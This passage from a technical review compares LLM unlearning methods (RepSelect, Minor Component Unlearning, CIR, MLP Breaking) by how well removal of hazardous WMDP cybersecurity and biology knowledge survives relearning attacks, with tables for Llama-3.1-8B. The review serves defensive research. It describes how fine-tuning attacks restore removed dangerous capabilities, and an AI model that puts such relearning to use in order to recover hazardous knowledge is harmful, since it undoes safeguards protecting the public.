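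Sondej and colleagues now recommend a different version from the one that produced these results. It takes the directions from the retain set's gradient instead of the forget set's, and divides by the squared singular values. They compared the two sources of directions, dividing by the squared values in both cases. On Qwen3.5-9B, with facts about famous people as the forget set, the answer probability after relearning was 23.8% with the retain set's directions and 37.5% with the forget set's. On WMDP the two differed by less than a point. A direction's rarity in the retain set may therefore be a better guide to which directions to edit than its rarity in the forget set.

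### Minor Component Unlearning

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reaches a similar diagnosis by following the model's internal state along each principal component. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the state in the original, unlearned and relearned model. The share of the change that relearning reverses along component $v_k$ is

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

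If unlearning moves the state from 10 to 2 along a strong component and relearning brings it back to 9, relearning has reversed 7/8 of the change, or 88%. If unlearning moves the state from 1.0 to 0.2 along a weak component and relearning brings it back to 0.3, relearning has reversed only 13%. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the strongest components, and relearning often reversed over 90% of the change along them but much less along the weak ones.

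The paper also gives a theory of why this happens. If the weights move so little that the model responds almost linearly, then after $T$ steps of relearning

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2 = 0.05$ for a strong component, 60 steps reverse 95% of the change. A component with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 3% in the same time and would need 6,000 steps to reach 95%. The formula therefore predicts slow recovery along weak components, not permanent removal. A second argument in the paper is that weak components mostly encode details of single examples, so gradients from other examples cancel out and may never restore them.

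The resulting method, *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), removes the average activation and the strongest components from the internal state before computing the unlearning loss. That loss can be RMU or Sondej and Yang's *MLP Breaking*, which pushes each MLP's output away from its original direction. Their unlearning method, CIR, is a predecessor of RepSelect that removes the strongest components from the activations and gradients that make up the update. MCU filters the loss instead, so MCU and CIR can be used together.

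The experiments use Deeb and Roger's held-out relearning test. Each cell gives accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining:

| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy (%) | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
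| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MCU alone helped little, except with RMU on Years. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU added another 3 to 9 points when used with MLP Breaking. Combining CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights where small changes have little effect, did better still on cybersecurity, at 28.5% after retraining. The test sets are small, with about 41 questions for cybersecurity and 29 for biology, so gaps of a few points are uncertain.

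A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of direction matters. It kept MLP Breaking and CIR fixed and removed the same number of components each time. On cybersecurity, accuracy after retraining was 31.6% when MCU removed the strongest components, 36.9% with middling ones and 37.6% with random directions. It was 37.2% with CIR alone, so only removing the strongest components helped. MCU also helped when two models had almost the same accuracy before retraining (23.6% and 23.9%). Retraining raised accuracy to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it.

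Removing the average activation turned out to be important, although the theory does not single it out. When MCU removed only principal components and left the average in place, biology accuracy after retraining was 35.4%, worse than with CIR alone. The theory may therefore be missing part of why the method works.

### Changing the model instead of the method

Both explanations assume that unlearning is harder when forgotten and retained knowledge share structure, or are *entangled*. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They did not delete the weights reserved for biology. More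 masking made the models' internal states for biology text easier to tell apart from those for other text, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

They then unlearned biology in each model and compared the damage to other text at the same level of forgetting. With WGA (a weighted form of gradient ascent) and RMU, the damage was about four times smaller in the most disentangled models than in the model trained normally. With a method that pushes the weights far from their starting values, it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. RMU's damage was tiny in every model, so its fourfold difference matters less in practice.

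Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. It also steers biology knowledge into a small set of reserved weights, which probably made that knowledge easier to locate. They measured damage to other text but did not run a relearning attack. If Sondej and Yang are right that more damaging unlearning is also easier to reverse, unlearning should last longer in the less entangled models, but nobody has tested this.

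### Two edits to the same layer

For anyone choosing between layers and neurons, the most useful figures are from Sondej and Yang, who varied the layers and the direction in one experiment. One of their losses was Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that pushes the model's internal state away from its original direction. The table shows accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions after a relearning attack, with the same limit on damage throughout:

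| Accuracy after attack (%) | Layers 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 55.2 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| Circuit Breakers with CIR | 51.0 | 43.7 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 51.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 47.4 | 37.4 | 44.5 | 48.2 | 41.0 |

The choice of layers changed the result by about 2 points without CIR, but once CIR restricted the direction of the update, the best and worst choices differed by about 9 points. In layers 6 to 12, adding CIR to the same loss lowered accuracy after the attack by 13.5 points. A poor result for a layer edit may therefore be due more to the direction of the update than to the layer, and comparing layers without restricting the direction could hide a real difference between them.

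A neuron mask also restricts the update's direction, but only along the axes of individual neurons. It can keep or drop each neuron's activation, like each number in the two-dimensional example, but it cannot remove a pattern spread across many neurons. Chen and colleagues' inert-weight argument has the same limit because it treats each input channel separately. The argument is also weaker when the attacker has text from the forget set, whereas RepSelect and MCU resisted retraining on part of that set fairly well.

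Restricting an update's direction does not always make the edit last. AlphaEdit also restricts the direction, but its edits to Llama-3.1-8B did not survive retraining. It also differs in its loss and in how many layers it changes, so the reason for its failure is unclear.

None of these papers compared a direction restriction with a mask over neurons or single weights under the same loss, utility limit and relearning attack. The main RepSelect comparison includes RMU but no neuron or weight method, and RepSelect and MCU have not been compared with each other. RepSelect edits only MLPs, so we also don't know whether the same filter would help in attention, although Sondej and colleagues found that an attacker's updates favour the strongest directions there about as much as in MLPs.
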